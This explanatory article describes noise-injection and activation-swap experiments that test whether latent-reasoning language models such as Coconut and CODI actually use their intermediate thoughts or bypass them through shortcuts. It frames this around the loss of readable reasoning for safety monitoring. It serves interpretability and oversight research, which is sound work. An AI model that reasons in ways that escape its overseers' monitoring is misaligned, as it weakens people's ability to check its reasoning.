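# Noise injection as a test of whether a language model relies on its intermediate computation

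## Latent reasoning and the question of reliance

Noise injection tests whether a language model's answer depends on the intermediate results the model computes on the way to it. The experimenter adds random numbers to one of those results, lets the model finish, and checks whether the answer changes. Researchers use the test mostly on latent reasoning models, which carry out their intermediate steps in vectors (lists of numbers) rather than writing them out as text. People can't read a vector as they would a sentence, so researchers need an experiment to find out whether the steps affect the answer.

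Part of the interest comes from AI safety. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues call monitoring written reasoning one of the best safety techniques available today. A model that reasons in vectors leaves no text to monitor. Tools that turn the vectors into words could make monitoring possible, but only if the model uses what those tools find.

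### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has one position in the sequence. The model looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. An embedding has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in many experiments on latent reasoning. It has 2,048 in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta.

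The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 small. At each position, a layer computes an update and adds it to the existing vector, so every position carries a running sum through the stack, called the residual stream. An activation is any vector that the model computes at one position and one layer.

The updates come from two sources, attention and a small feed-forward network. Attention is the only way information moves between positions. Each position forms a query vector and compares it with key vectors from itself and every earlier position, but never from later ones. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of that position's value vector in the update. The feed-forward network works on each position separately.

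Before either component reads the residual stream, the model normalises a copy of it by rescaling the vector to a standard size, leaving the stream itself unchanged. The model normalises the stream once more after the top layer to produce the last hidden state, hₜ at position t. It then multiplies hₜ by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 rows for GPT-2). This gives each token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

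### From written steps to latent thoughts

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as text before its answer. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence, looks up its embedding and runs again. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes it, each reasoning step has to collapse into a token before the model can act on it further. (That is slightly too strong. Later positions can also attend to the activations at earlier ones, so the token is not the only channel.)

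Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the collapse. Their method, Coconut, changes what the model receives as its next input, e:

- Written reasoning: eₜ₊₁ = E(xₜ₊₁), the embedding of a token x that the model picks using softmax(W hₜ).
- Latent reasoning: eₜ₊₁ = hₜ, the last hidden state itself.

A vector that the model feeds back in this way is called a latent thought. Coconut produces a fixed number of them, six for arithmetic problems, and then a special marker switches the model back to ordinary text for the answer. One attraction is speed, since Coconut generated about 8 tokens per arithmetic problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning. The other is that a vector doesn't have to represent a single word, so it could in principle hold several candidate next steps at once.

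### How four methods train their thoughts

The feedback rule doesn't specify what a thought should contain, so training has to determine that. In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of doing this.

Coconut starts from a model that writes out its solutions. At stage k of training, k × c latent thoughts replace the first k written steps, with c set to two for arithmetic and one for logic. The model learns to predict the remaining text, which by the last stage is only the answer. The loss (the error that training reduces) does not apply to the thoughts directly. Hao and colleagues stress that the objective does not push a thought to summarise the step it replaced, only to help predict the text that follows.

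*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on two tasks at once. In the teacher task, the model learns to write the steps and the answer. In the student task, it produces six latent thoughts and then answers. Each thought passes through a small two-layer network and a normalisation before re-entering the model. An extra loss pulls the student's activations towards the teacher's across all layers, but only at the colon in "The answer is:". Shen and colleagues left the final written step out of the teacher's text because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from it and skip the reasoning. When they included that step, GPT-2's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 43.7% to 31.7%.

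Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, found that Coconut's training could collapse when they raised the number of thoughts to five. Accuracy dropped to 12.5%, and the thoughts became nearly identical, containing numbers but almost no trace of plus or minus signs. To prevent this, they add a second network, a decoder, that receives only the k-th thought and must write out the k-th reasoning step from it. They backpropagate the decoder's errors into the thought during training, then discard the decoder. SIM-CoT can be added to either Coconut or CODI, and Cui and colleagues tested the CODI version.

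*Think Silently, Think Fast* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoLaR, in which each thought stands for a group of c consecutive tokens from the written reasoning. The target for each thought is the sum of those tokens' embeddings divided by √c. Tan and colleagues chose √c because averaging would shrink the vectors, although Cui and colleagues describe the target as an average. An added output module learns to predict a mean and a spread for the next group's target, and the model draws its thought from that distribution, so a CoLaR thought contains some randomness by design. A later stage of reinforcement learning rewards thoughts that lead to correct answers.

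Cui and colleagues call Coconut and CODI weakly supervised, and SIM-CoT and CoLaR strongly supervised. Both weakly supervised methods learn from written reasoning, but neither has a loss term that specifies what a particular thought should contain. Coconut trains its thoughts only through their effect on the text that follows, and CODI only through their effect on the state just before the answer. SIM-CoT ties each thought to one written step, and CoLaR ties each to a few written tokens. The training objective of a weakly supervised model therefore doesn't force it to rely on its thoughts if it can reach the answer another way.

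### Two benchmarks

Most of the experiments use two sets of questions. One is GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. In an example from Tan and colleagues, 7 spoons cost $21, and the question is what 5 spoons would cost at the same price each. The solution has two steps, 21/7 = 3 and 5 × 3 = 15. Models are usually trained on an enlarged version with about 385,000 problems, whose solutions contain only equations like these.

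Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to require planning. Its questions use invented words so that a model cannot answer from world knowledge. One example asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The relevant facts are that Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. These facts are scattered among twenty other statements that are not part of this chain. A model that guesses between the two names will be right half the time, so chance accuracy on ProsQA is 50%. On GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, a guess is almost never right, so 50% accuracy is far above chance.

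### Decodable and used

The logit lens multiplies a latent thought by W, as if the model were about to write a token, and shows which tokens score highest. The results are often sensible. For problems that CODI answered correctly, Shen and colleagues found the expected intermediate results among the top five tokens in 97.1% of one-step cases and 75.0% of three-step cases. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) searched for whole solutions, allowing numbers from the question to count as parts of a solution. They found one in 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems that their models got right, depending on the model, compared with 2% to 8% for solutions borrowed from other problems.

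Being able to decode those results doesn't show that the model uses them to solve the problem. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) calls decodability "a property of a reader". In a problem like those Cywinski and colleagues used, a team has 3 members, recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. Their CODI model's third thought decodes to 8 and its fifth to 16, on the way to 24. But the position that produces the answer can attend to the question as well as to the thoughts, so it might take the 8 from the third thought or add 3 and 5 again. The logit lens would show the same 8 either way.

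This worry arose before latent reasoning, over probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang (2019) and Belinkov (2022) for it. There are now concrete cases in which what a probe can decode differs from what the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from the activations at the objects' positions, yet replacing those activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered little, but replacing the activations flipped the prediction. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a recurrent network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku in its hidden states. Removing the directions that the probes had found did about as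 much damage as removing random ones, although interventions on the whole state had far stronger effects.

So the experimenter has to change the vector and see what happens to the answer. Cywinski and colleagues overwrote thoughts with averages from other problems. Accuracy held when the other problems shared the same intermediate values, but when the values differed, overwriting the third or fifth thought lowered it. Planting a different value in the fifth thought produced the answer implied by that value in only a minority of cases, but much more often than a random vector did. For that model and those templates, the decoded numbers had some effect on the answer.

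Interventions can also fail. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports an attempt to push activations in the direction a probe associated with a different answer. The method failed a check set in advance, so the paper draws no causal conclusion either way.

### Content, position and training

In this report, a model relies on an intermediate vector if its answer depends on the vector's content. An experimenter can show this by changing the vector while keeping the question, the number of positions and the model's weights fixed. Reliance can vary by vector and by kind of question. For example, a model may rely on its third vector but not its sixth, or rely on its vectors for arithmetic but not for logic.

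The definition is narrow because a latent reasoning model can beat an ordinary one for reasons unrelated to the content of its thoughts. An extra position gives the model more computation before it answers, whatever the input vector. The training may also have improved the weights in ways that help even when the model produces no thoughts. Hao and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2 that separate these benefits. One went through Coconut's staged training with no thoughts. Another had the same learned "pause" token in place of every thought, so the inserted inputs carried no information about the question.

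| GPT-2 version | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no intermediate steps | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Staged training, no thoughts | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Staged training, pause tokens as thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 77.5% |

The first row is the direct-answer baseline. Coconut beats it by 20.3 percentage points on ProsQA, and the staged training alone accounts for 18.8 of those points. On GSM8K the gain is 17.6 points, of which 10.0 appear only when real thoughts replace the pause tokens. (The paper does not report these differences.) The results are consistent with thoughts mattering for arithmetic and hardly at all for this kind of logic puzzle. However, the models were trained separately, so comparing their scores cannot establish how any of them reaches its answers.

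Cywinski and colleagues made the comparison more controlled by training a single model that could answer directly, with written steps or with latent thoughts. It scored 41.6% on GSM8K with latent thoughts and 36.7% when answering directly, a gap of about 5 points. Shen and colleagues had originally compared CODI with a separate model that had no exposure to written reasoning, and found a gap of nearly 25 points.

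Swapping thoughts between questions tests more directly whether their content matters, since every position stays filled and the weights do not change. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, did this with four models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Falcon 3 7B's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 23.7% when it received another question's written reasoning, but only from 74.4% to 71.0% when it received another question's Coconut thoughts. The other three models showed the same contrast. But Zhang and colleagues had taught the models latent reasoning on a logic dataset, so the thoughts may have contributed little on exam questions even before the swap.

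Swapping one latent thought for another gives the model a familiar kind of vector, but the new thought may have much in common with the original. Adding random noise much larger than the thought removes almost all of the original content while leaving the position and the weights unchanged, but the resulting input is unlike any in the model's training.

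## The noise test step by step and its first results

In February 2026, Cui and colleagues ran this test on the four latent methods, Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR. They tested a GPT-2 version and a Llama 3.2 1B version of each on GSM8K and ProsQA. For comparison, they ran the same test on models that write out their reasoning.

### The procedure

1. The model answers the question normally. This is the clean run.
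2. In a second run on the same question, the model produces its latent thoughts without interference.
3. The experimenter waits until the model switches from latent reasoning to answering. Coconut and CODI switch after a fixed number of thoughts, whereas a CoLaR model determines for itself when to stop.
4. The experimenter draws a noise vector ε, with one random number per coordinate. Each number comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 100.
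5. The experimenter adds the noise to the embedding of the latent thought, so that e becomes e + ε.
6. The model generates its answer from the question and the corrupted input.
7. After the whole test set, the experimenter compares accuracy under noise with accuracy in the clean runs.

A noise scale of 100 makes the noise vector roughly a hundred times as long as an average thought (calculated from the norms Cui and colleagues report).

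Step 3 adds the noise after the model has finished reasoning, so the noise affects only what the model can read back when it answers. Each latent thought depends on the ones before it, so noise added to the first thought during reasoning would spoil all the later ones. In the written-reasoning models, the noise goes into the embedding of the last reasoning token before the answer.

### What reliance and shortcuts predict

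Information about the question can reach the answer through the thoughts or directly from the question's tokens. The noise blocks only the first route. Everything else is held fixed, so any change in accuracy comes from the corrupted vector.

If a model relies entirely on its thoughts, noise should reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing, which is close to 0% on GSM8K and about 50% on ProsQA. If it uses a shortcut, accuracy should barely change. If it does some of each, for example by answering easy problems directly and using its thoughts for longer ones, accuracy should fall partway.

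High accuracy under noise is hard to explain unless the model has another way to reach the answer. Low accuracy is more ambiguous, because the model might rely on the intermediate computation, or such an extreme input could disrupt its processing generally.

### Accuracy with and without noise

Each cell gives accuracy in the clean run, then accuracy under noise, in percent.

| Method | GPT-2, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, ProsQA |
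|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 34.09 → 3.79 | 97.80 → 89.00 | 36.97 → 20.61 | 99.40 → 99.40 |
| CODI | 43.59 → 8.87 | 80.80 → 80.80 | 55.57 → 27.45 | 100.00 → 99.60 |
| SIM-CoT | 42.23 → 7.05 | 80.60 → 75.60 | 56.03 → 10.08 | 100.00 → 97.60 |
| CoLaR | 18.44 → 2.84 | 77.52 → 46.80 | 25.23 → 3.32 | 98.20 → 60.92 |
| Written reasoning | 43.56 → 0.08 | 81.00 → 0.00 | 61.74 → 0.03 | 90.60 → 0.40 |

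On ProsQA, the noise made little difference to most of the latent models. The Llama version of Coconut got 497 of the 500 test questions right both with and without noise, and the Llama version of CODI got two fewer right with noise. CoLaR was the exception, and its accuracy fell by 37 points on Llama and 31 on GPT-2. The results for the GPT-2 versions of CODI and SIM-CoT are less informative, because the thoughts may never have added much to these models. They scored just under 81% with clean thoughts, compared with 76.7% for the direct-answer baseline that Hao and colleagues measured.

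On GSM8K, every latent model loses a large part of its accuracy. The Llama version of CODI keeps the most, at 27.45%. Shen and colleagues reported 30.9% for a Llama model trained to answer directly, so the noise removes about as much accuracy as latent reasoning had added. The GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI fall well below the direct-answer baselines for GPT-2, 16.5% (Hao and colleagues) and 19.1% (Shen and colleagues). Either these models had little ability to answer directly, or the noise disrupted that ability too.

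Cui and colleagues treat any accuracy that survives the noise as a sign of shortcuts. This interpretation is convincing at 99% on ProsQA and reasonable at 27% on GSM8K. It is much weaker at 3%, where a few easy problems or lucky answers could account for the whole score.

The written-reasoning models' scores fall to nearly zero, and Cui and colleagues take the contrast with the latent-reasoning models as evidence that written steps are harder to bypass than latent ones. The comparison is imperfect because the noise affects only one token and leaves the rest of the written solution readable. The ProsQA scores of 0.40% and 0.00% are also far below chance, so the models lost more than the content of their reasoning.

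Cui and colleagues suggest that ProsQA allows shortcuts that GSM8K mostly doesn't because it has simpler logic and more repetitive patterns, so a model can pick up on surface cues. The answer format may matter too. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) trained two GPT-2 Coconut models on the same GSM8K problems. One had to produce the number, and the other chose between the right answer and a wrong one. At points throughout training, they replaced all the thoughts with norm-matched noise. The flip rate rose during training for the open-ended model and fell for the two-choice model, as it did on ProsQA. So even on arithmetic problems, a model may not rely on its thoughts if it only has to pick between two options.

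Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve a shortcut. They added noise at a range of levels to the hidden states of a GPT-2 Coconut model and found a similar contrast, in which accuracy fell quickly on GSM8K but stayed fairly stable on ProsQA. In their view, a slightly shifted thought can still lead to the right answer in a search problem, while arithmetic requires the thought to stay within a narrow region. This could be true of small noise, but it doesn't fit the result at σ = 100, where the corrupted thought is far from the original.

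### Removing the thoughts altogether

Cui and colleagues also varied the number of latent steps each model took before answering, down to zero. For CoLaR, they fixed the number of steps and forced an answer by inserting the token that triggers it.

On ProsQA, accuracy barely changed for Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT, even with no latent steps, but CoLaR fell to about chance. On GSM8K, accuracy generally rose with more steps, though it was usually above zero without any. The Llama version of CODI got around 30% right with no latent steps, close to its 27.45% under noise and to the 30.9% that Shen and colleagues' direct-answer model scored. CoLaR dropped to nearly zero.

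Adding noise is a useful second test because its side effects differ from those of removing the thoughts. Removal shortens the sequence and takes away computation, while noise preserves the length and the amount of computation but puts an unusual vector into the model. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT largely keep their accuracy on ProsQA under both tests, so a quirk of either intervention is unlikely to explain the result.

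Dilgren and Wiegreffe found much the same with Coconut and CODI. They stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five of the usual six thoughts and checked whether the answer matched the one the model gave after all six. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, an easier benchmark of the same kind, the latent-reasoning models rarely needed any thoughts to reach their final answer, while models with written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. On GSM8K, all the models needed at least some of their reasoning.

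These results seem to conflict with Hao and colleagues' finding that Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA improved as it used more thoughts. But their model was supposed to write out any steps the thoughts had not covered, so with fewer thoughts it had to write more. Models that write out ProsQA solutions often invent facts or reason toward the wrong target. The improvement may therefore reflect fewer written mistakes rather than better latent reasoning.

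Cui and colleagues also looked at which tokens received the most attention while Coconut generated its answer. They left out the most-attended token, which draws attention whatever the content. In a ProsQA example, the ten most-attended tokens that remained all came from the question, while in a GSM8K example, most were latent thoughts. These patterns fit the other results, but they come from one example per benchmark, and attention weights alone don't establish what caused an answer.

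### Does stronger supervision produce more reliance?

Cui and colleagues argue that requiring specific content in the thoughts makes a model less likely to learn a direct mapping from question to answer.

The best evidence for this is the comparison of CODI with SIM-CoT, because SIM-CoT here is CODI with a decoder added during training. On GSM8K with Llama, the two have almost the same accuracy without noise, but noise lowers CODI's accuracy by 28 points and SIM-CoT's by 46. SIM-CoT also loses more in the other three comparisons, though by only 0.5 to 5 points. Their training also differed in other ways. Cui and colleagues used released models for GSM8K where they could, and in their own settings, SIM-CoT trains for 40 passes through the data and CODI for 20.

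CoLaR shows the largest effect, but its design differs from the others in much more than supervision, and its accuracy on GSM8K without noise is less than half of CODI's.

Some results don't fit the pattern. On GSM8K with GPT-2, the weakly supervised Coconut falls to 3.79%, lower than SIM-CoT at 7.05%. On ProsQA, SIM-CoT loses only 2.4 points with Llama and 5 with GPT-2, despite its strong supervision. These small losses are less surprising given that SIM-CoT's training makes the steps decodable but does not make the model use them.

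Cui and colleagues also argue that strong supervision has a drawback, because it limits a thought's ability to represent several possibilities at once. They sampled 100 answers to each GSM8K problem and counted the distinct ones. With GPT-2, a modified Coconut averaged 15.8 distinct answers, CODI 13.0, SIM-CoT 13.6 and CoLaR 3.2. With Llama, however, CoLaR averaged 7.6 and CODI only 6.4. The evidence for the drawback therefore comes mainly from CoLaR's result with GPT-2.

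More possibilities did not bring higher accuracy. In a related experiment, the modified Coconut model took five latent steps and then sampled the rest of its solution 100 times. At least one sample was right for 69% of problems, but the most common answer was right for only 39%. When the model wrote out the first five steps instead, both figures were 44%.

### Using the test to judge a training method

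In an appendix, Cui and colleagues describe changing Coconut's training to see whether they could remove the shortcut on ProsQA.

They had noticed that Coconut seemed to forget its early training. By the end, if it received fewer thoughts than usual, it no longer wrote out the remaining steps, as it had in the early stages, but tended to answer immediately. Cui and colleagues suspected that the later stages had overwritten what the earlier ones taught, and they made two changes:

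- **Reusing earlier data.** At training stage k, the model also sees examples from every earlier stage i, in proportion to i + 1. By calculation, only a quarter of the examples at stage 6 belong to that stage, and the rest come from earlier ones.
- **Supervising only the next step.** In the early stages, the model learns to predict just the next written step after its latent thoughts. The loss leaves out the later steps and the answer, so the model gets less practice at going straight from question to answer.

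The first change alone raised GPT-2's clean accuracy on GSM8K from 34.09% to 41.06%. On ProsQA, the results were:

| Coconut version (GPT-2, ProsQA) | Clean | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.80% | 97.80% |
| Reusing earlier data | 97.40% | 94.80% |
| Supervising only the next step | 93.60% | 93.80% |
| Both changes | 93.60% | 4.40% |

Neither change has much effect alone, but together they lower accuracy under noise from 97.80% to 4.40%. The last two versions have identical clean accuracy, so an ordinary evaluation would not distinguish them, but their accuracy under noise differs by 89 points.

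Here a large drop counts as success, because the aim was a model that cannot work without its thoughts. Cui and colleagues conclude that the two changes together effectively eliminate the shortcut, though clean accuracy falls by 4.2 points. The noise result shows that the new model is far more sensitive to its thoughts. It is less clear whether the model now reasons through them step by step, since 4.40% is again far below chance.

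Jin and colleagues provide separate evidence that Coconut's training schedule contributes to the problem. They edited one fact in each of 405 ProsQA questions so that the other answer became correct, then checked whether models that had answered the original correctly would switch. During the second and third stages of training, GPT-2 Coconut's accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the share of its correct answers that switched after the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. This loss of sensitivity to the edited facts came later when Jin and colleagues postponed the move to fully latent reasoning. Supervising each step directly at the positions of the latent thoughts made the models more responsive to the edits in later stages.

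### Details missing from the paper

Cui and colleagues do not make clear whether they corrupted one latent thought or all of them. They describe adding noise to "the embedding corresponding to the latent token", which suggests one, but elsewhere they refer to perturbing the latent steps. If only the last of six thoughts was noisy, the model could still have read intermediate results from the other five, and high accuracy would not prove that it had used a shortcut.

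Jin and colleagues largely resolve this for ProsQA because they replaced every thought. In their Llama Coconut model, norm-matched noise changed 4.75% of answers at the first latent checkpoint they tested and none at the end of training. In their final CODI model, it changed 1.40%. No such check exists for Llama on GSM8K, but CODI's score of around 30% without any thoughts suggests that direct answering could account for most of the accuracy that remained with noise.

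The paper also omits the number of noise vectors per question and gives no error bars. The following calculations, which Cui and colleagues do not report, suggest how many runs some of the scores come from. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and all the noise scores for CODI and SIM-CoT correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, such as 362 for 27.45%, which suggests a single run for each. CoLaR's 60.92% on ProsQA cannot come from a single run, since it would mean 304.6 correct answers out of 500. It fits an average over five runs, which is how Tan and colleagues evaluated CoLaR. The 0.03% for written reasoning on Llama must also be an average, because it amounts to less than half a question.

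The two tables give different results for the original Coconut model under noise. Both list a clean accuracy of 97.80% on ProsQA for the GPT-2 version, but its accuracy under noise is 89.00% in the main table and 97.80% in the appendix, a difference of 44 questions. If each question had its own random noise, chance would typically shift the total by about 7 questions or fewer (again a calculation). Cui and colleagues may have used one noise vector for the whole test set, corrupted a different number of thoughts in the two experiments, or made an error in one of the tables. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the effect of the modified training, but its unknown cause could easily account for a difference of 5 or 10 points between two methods in the main table.

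## Choosing where to inject the noise

Noise can be added to one latent thought or all of them, at the input or at a deeper layer, and during the latent steps or after them. Each choice blocks different information, so the same model can seem to rely on its thoughts in one version of the test but not in another.

### The routes to the answer

In a model with six latent thoughts, the sequence runs in this order:

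question → begin marker → thoughts 1 to 6 → end marker → answer prefix → answer

The two markers are special tokens that switch latent reasoning on and off. The answer prefix is ordinary text, such as "The answer is:" in CODI. Dilgren and Wiegreffe show that the last hidden state at the begin marker becomes thought 1, the one at thought 1's position becomes thought 2, and so on. Thought 6's position also produces a hidden state, but the model never feeds it back, because the end marker comes next.

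The model also caches each position's keys and values from every layer, and later positions can attend to them. A thought can therefore affect the answer both by shaping the next thought and through the keys and values cached at its own position.

The read-out position can draw on all of these sources:

| Source | Noise in thought 6 only | Noise in all six thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Question tokens | Open | Open |
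| Begin marker | Open | Open |
| Thoughts 1 to 5 | Open | Corrupted |
| Thought 6 | Corrupted | Corrupted |
| End marker and answer prefix | Can still collect information from the question and thoughts 1 to 5 | Can still collect information from the question |

A model that reads the question directly is not always taking a shortcut. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model on a small arithmetic task. The model receives three numbers, multiplies the first two and adds 1, then multiplies the result by the third and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For 7, 4 and 3, the intermediate result is 29 and the answer is 38.

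The intermediate result reached the answer through the thoughts, but the third number came directly from the question. When Liang and Pan changed the third number, restoring the original activations at the read-out position after the second layer always recovered the original answer, while restoring them at the thoughts' positions never did. The answer depends on both routes, so noise in the thoughts would remove the intermediate result, 29, but leave the third number, 3.

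### One thought or all of them

A model may hold the same intermediate result in several places, so adding noise to one of them may change nothing. In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In their GPT-2 Coconut model, the logit lens shows 30 as the top token for thought 2 and 40 as the top token for thought 5. The 30 appears again as the second-ranked token for thought 6. If noise destroyed thought 6, both numbers would still be available at earlier positions, and the model could add them to get the answer, 70.

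Liang and Pan measured how much each position could contribute to the answer. On problems that their model had answered correctly, they blocked the read-out position from attending to the two markers and all six thoughts. Accuracy fell to 3.8%, close to the 2% expected from guessing. They then unblocked one position at a time.

In a second experiment, they replaced the activations at one position with those from another problem that had the same third number but a different intermediate result. They counted how often the model switched to the other problem's answer.

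| Position | Accuracy when only this position is readable | Switches to the other problem's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Begin marker | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Thought 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| Thought 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| Thought 3 | 94% | not reported |
| Thought 4 | 80% | not reported |
| Thought 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Thought 6 | 28% | about 0% |
| End marker | 4% | about 0% |

The two columns differ most at the begin marker. The read-out position gets almost nothing directly from the marker, but swapping the marker's state usually changes the answer, presumably because the altered state feeds into all six thoughts. When only thought 5 is readable, it can supply the intermediate result in about half the cases, but swapping it alone has almost no effect while thoughts 1 to 4 still hold the original.

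This model clearly relies on its thoughts, yet noise in thought 6 alone would probably leave its accuracy almost intact. (This is an inference, since Liang and Pan blocked and swapped activations rather than adding noise.)

A probe could already read the intermediate result at the begin marker, before the first thought. The thoughts may therefore have carried a result that the model had largely computed by then. Injecting noise into the thoughts could show that the answer depends on them, but not that the model did the calculation there.

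Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, found a similar spread across positions in a GPT-2 CODI model. In one of their problems, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 13. They copied in stored keys and values from a second problem in which 11 red balls remained, and checked whether the model then favoured 19 (11 red plus 8 blue) over a fixed set of alternatives. Across problems of this kind, the model favoured the target answer 20.3% of the time when they replaced the keys and values of only the last thought, and 98.4% to 100% of the time when they replaced those of the last three or more. These swaps also copied the current hidden state, which had no effect when copied alone.

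Corrupting all the thoughts together avoids the problem of duplicate copies but doesn't show which thought mattered. Leaving one thought clean at a time, as Liang and Pan did with attention, shows which thoughts are enough on their own to support the answer. Corrupting one at a time shows which thoughts contain information the model can't get elsewhere.

Adding noise to every thought may still miss the information that determines the answer. In Ding and colleagues' 8B-parameter Llama models, swapping the stored keys and values of all the thoughts never produced the target answer on the main tasks. Swapping those of the question produced it 99% to 100% of the time, and the swap already worked before the first latent step. Noise in the thoughts would therefore probably have little effect on these models' answers.

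The routes can also vary between training runs. When Ding and colleagues trained three new GPT-2 CODI models, swapping the thoughts alone succeeded 21% to 43% of the time, swapping the question alone 14% to 43%, and swapping both 87% to 91%. All three models were accurate, but none reproduced the original model's pattern. A site that worked on one model may therefore not be the right one for another, even if both were trained with the same method.

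### During the latent steps or afterwards

The timing of the noise matters as much as its position. Suppose an experimenter wants to corrupt thought 2 in Carmen's problem. There are at least three ways to do it (the comparison is worked out here from the architecture):

| Procedure | Thought 2 | Thoughts 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Add noise as soon as the model produces thought 2, then let it continue | Noisy | The model computes new ones from the corrupted state |
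| Let the model finish, then rerun only the position of thought 2 with noise | Noisy | Inputs, keys and values all stay the same |
| Let the model finish, then rerun the whole sequence with noise in thought 2 and the recorded thoughts elsewhere | Noisy | Inputs stay the same, but most keys and values change |

If the model continues from the noisy thought, it has to compute the 40 in thought 5 and the second copy of the 30 in thought 6 after the noise. It may lose both numbers, even though the experimenter added noise to only one thought. The noise doesn't affect thought 1 or the question, because they come earlier.

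If the experimenter reruns only the position of thought 2, the 40 and the second 30 stay the same. This tests whether the answer depends on information that later tokens get directly from thought 2. Letting the noise spread tests whether the answer depends on thought 2 in any way, including through the thoughts that follow.

Rerunning the whole sequence falls between the two. Thoughts 3 to 6 enter the model unchanged, but their positions attend to the noisy thought. Their first-layer keys and values stay clean because these depend only on each position's own input. The noise can affect those in higher layers. An experimenter who means to corrupt one thought may therefore corrupt several by rerunning more than necessary.

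Adding noise to thought 6 gives the same result under all three procedures, because no thoughts come after it. Thoughts 1 to 5 keep their clean keys and values, so the answer can still draw on all five.

Adding noise to a position's input after the model has processed it has no effect unless the experimenter reruns that position, because the model uses the stored keys and values when it computes later tokens. This is a particular risk with CoLaR because it has to process its latest thought before it can determine whether to stop. By the time the experimenter knows which thought is the last, its clean keys and values may already be in the cache. Cui and colleagues do not describe how they handled the cache, although CoLaR's large losses suggest that the noise did reach the model.

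Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, overwrote one thought at a time, usually with zeros, and had the model recompute all the later ones so that the effects could spread. They checked the final answer, and also made the model answer from each later step to measure how far its output probabilities had moved. Changing a step in written reasoning usually had its strongest effect at the next step, but in latent reasoning the strongest effect often came later. In Coconut, an early thought often had its strongest effect at the last step.

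Li and colleagues interpret the effect of changing thought 1 on step 6 as influence that bypasses the steps in between. Their procedure can't establish that, because changing thought 1 also changes thoughts 2 to 5, which may in turn affect step 6. Holding thoughts 2 to 5 fixed would isolate the direct effect.

### Early and late thoughts

If noise spreads to later thoughts, any comparison is biased towards finding early thoughts more influential, since damage to thought 1 can reach the five thoughts after it, while thought 6 has none after it. This matters for the claim in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) that early thoughts are "causal hubs" with disproportionate control over the answer.

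They worked with Coconut and CODI versions of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each using six thoughts. They do not name the model that produced the following results.

| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all six thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only thought 1 | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate thought 2 towards a thought from a similar solved problem | 21.5% | +0.85 |
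| Move thought 2 in the direction that favours the correct answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Replace all thoughts with another problem's | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Replace written reasoning with another problem's | 95.0% | −4.51 |

The removal results are weak evidence for the claim. Removing every thought leaves 89.3% of answers unchanged, so the thoughts as a group have limited influence. Keeping thought 1 lowers the flip rate by only 2 percentage points. The flip rate does fall as the model keeps more thoughts, but Chang and colleagues always removed thoughts from the end. They never removed an early thought while keeping the late ones, or kept only a late one.

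The two edits to thought 2 change about twice as many answers as removing all six thoughts, even though they change the thought's length only slightly or not at all. But both edits push the model towards a chosen answer, so they measure how far someone could steer the model through thought 2. That may be much further than the thought's original content moved it. Random noise has no target answer, so its effect could be much smaller.

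Chang and colleagues also do not report matching edits to the other five thoughts. They describe editing "cached latent vectors" but do not say whether the model then recomputed thoughts 3 to 6, so a large effect at thought 2 could reflect that thought's own importance or the number of thoughts after it.

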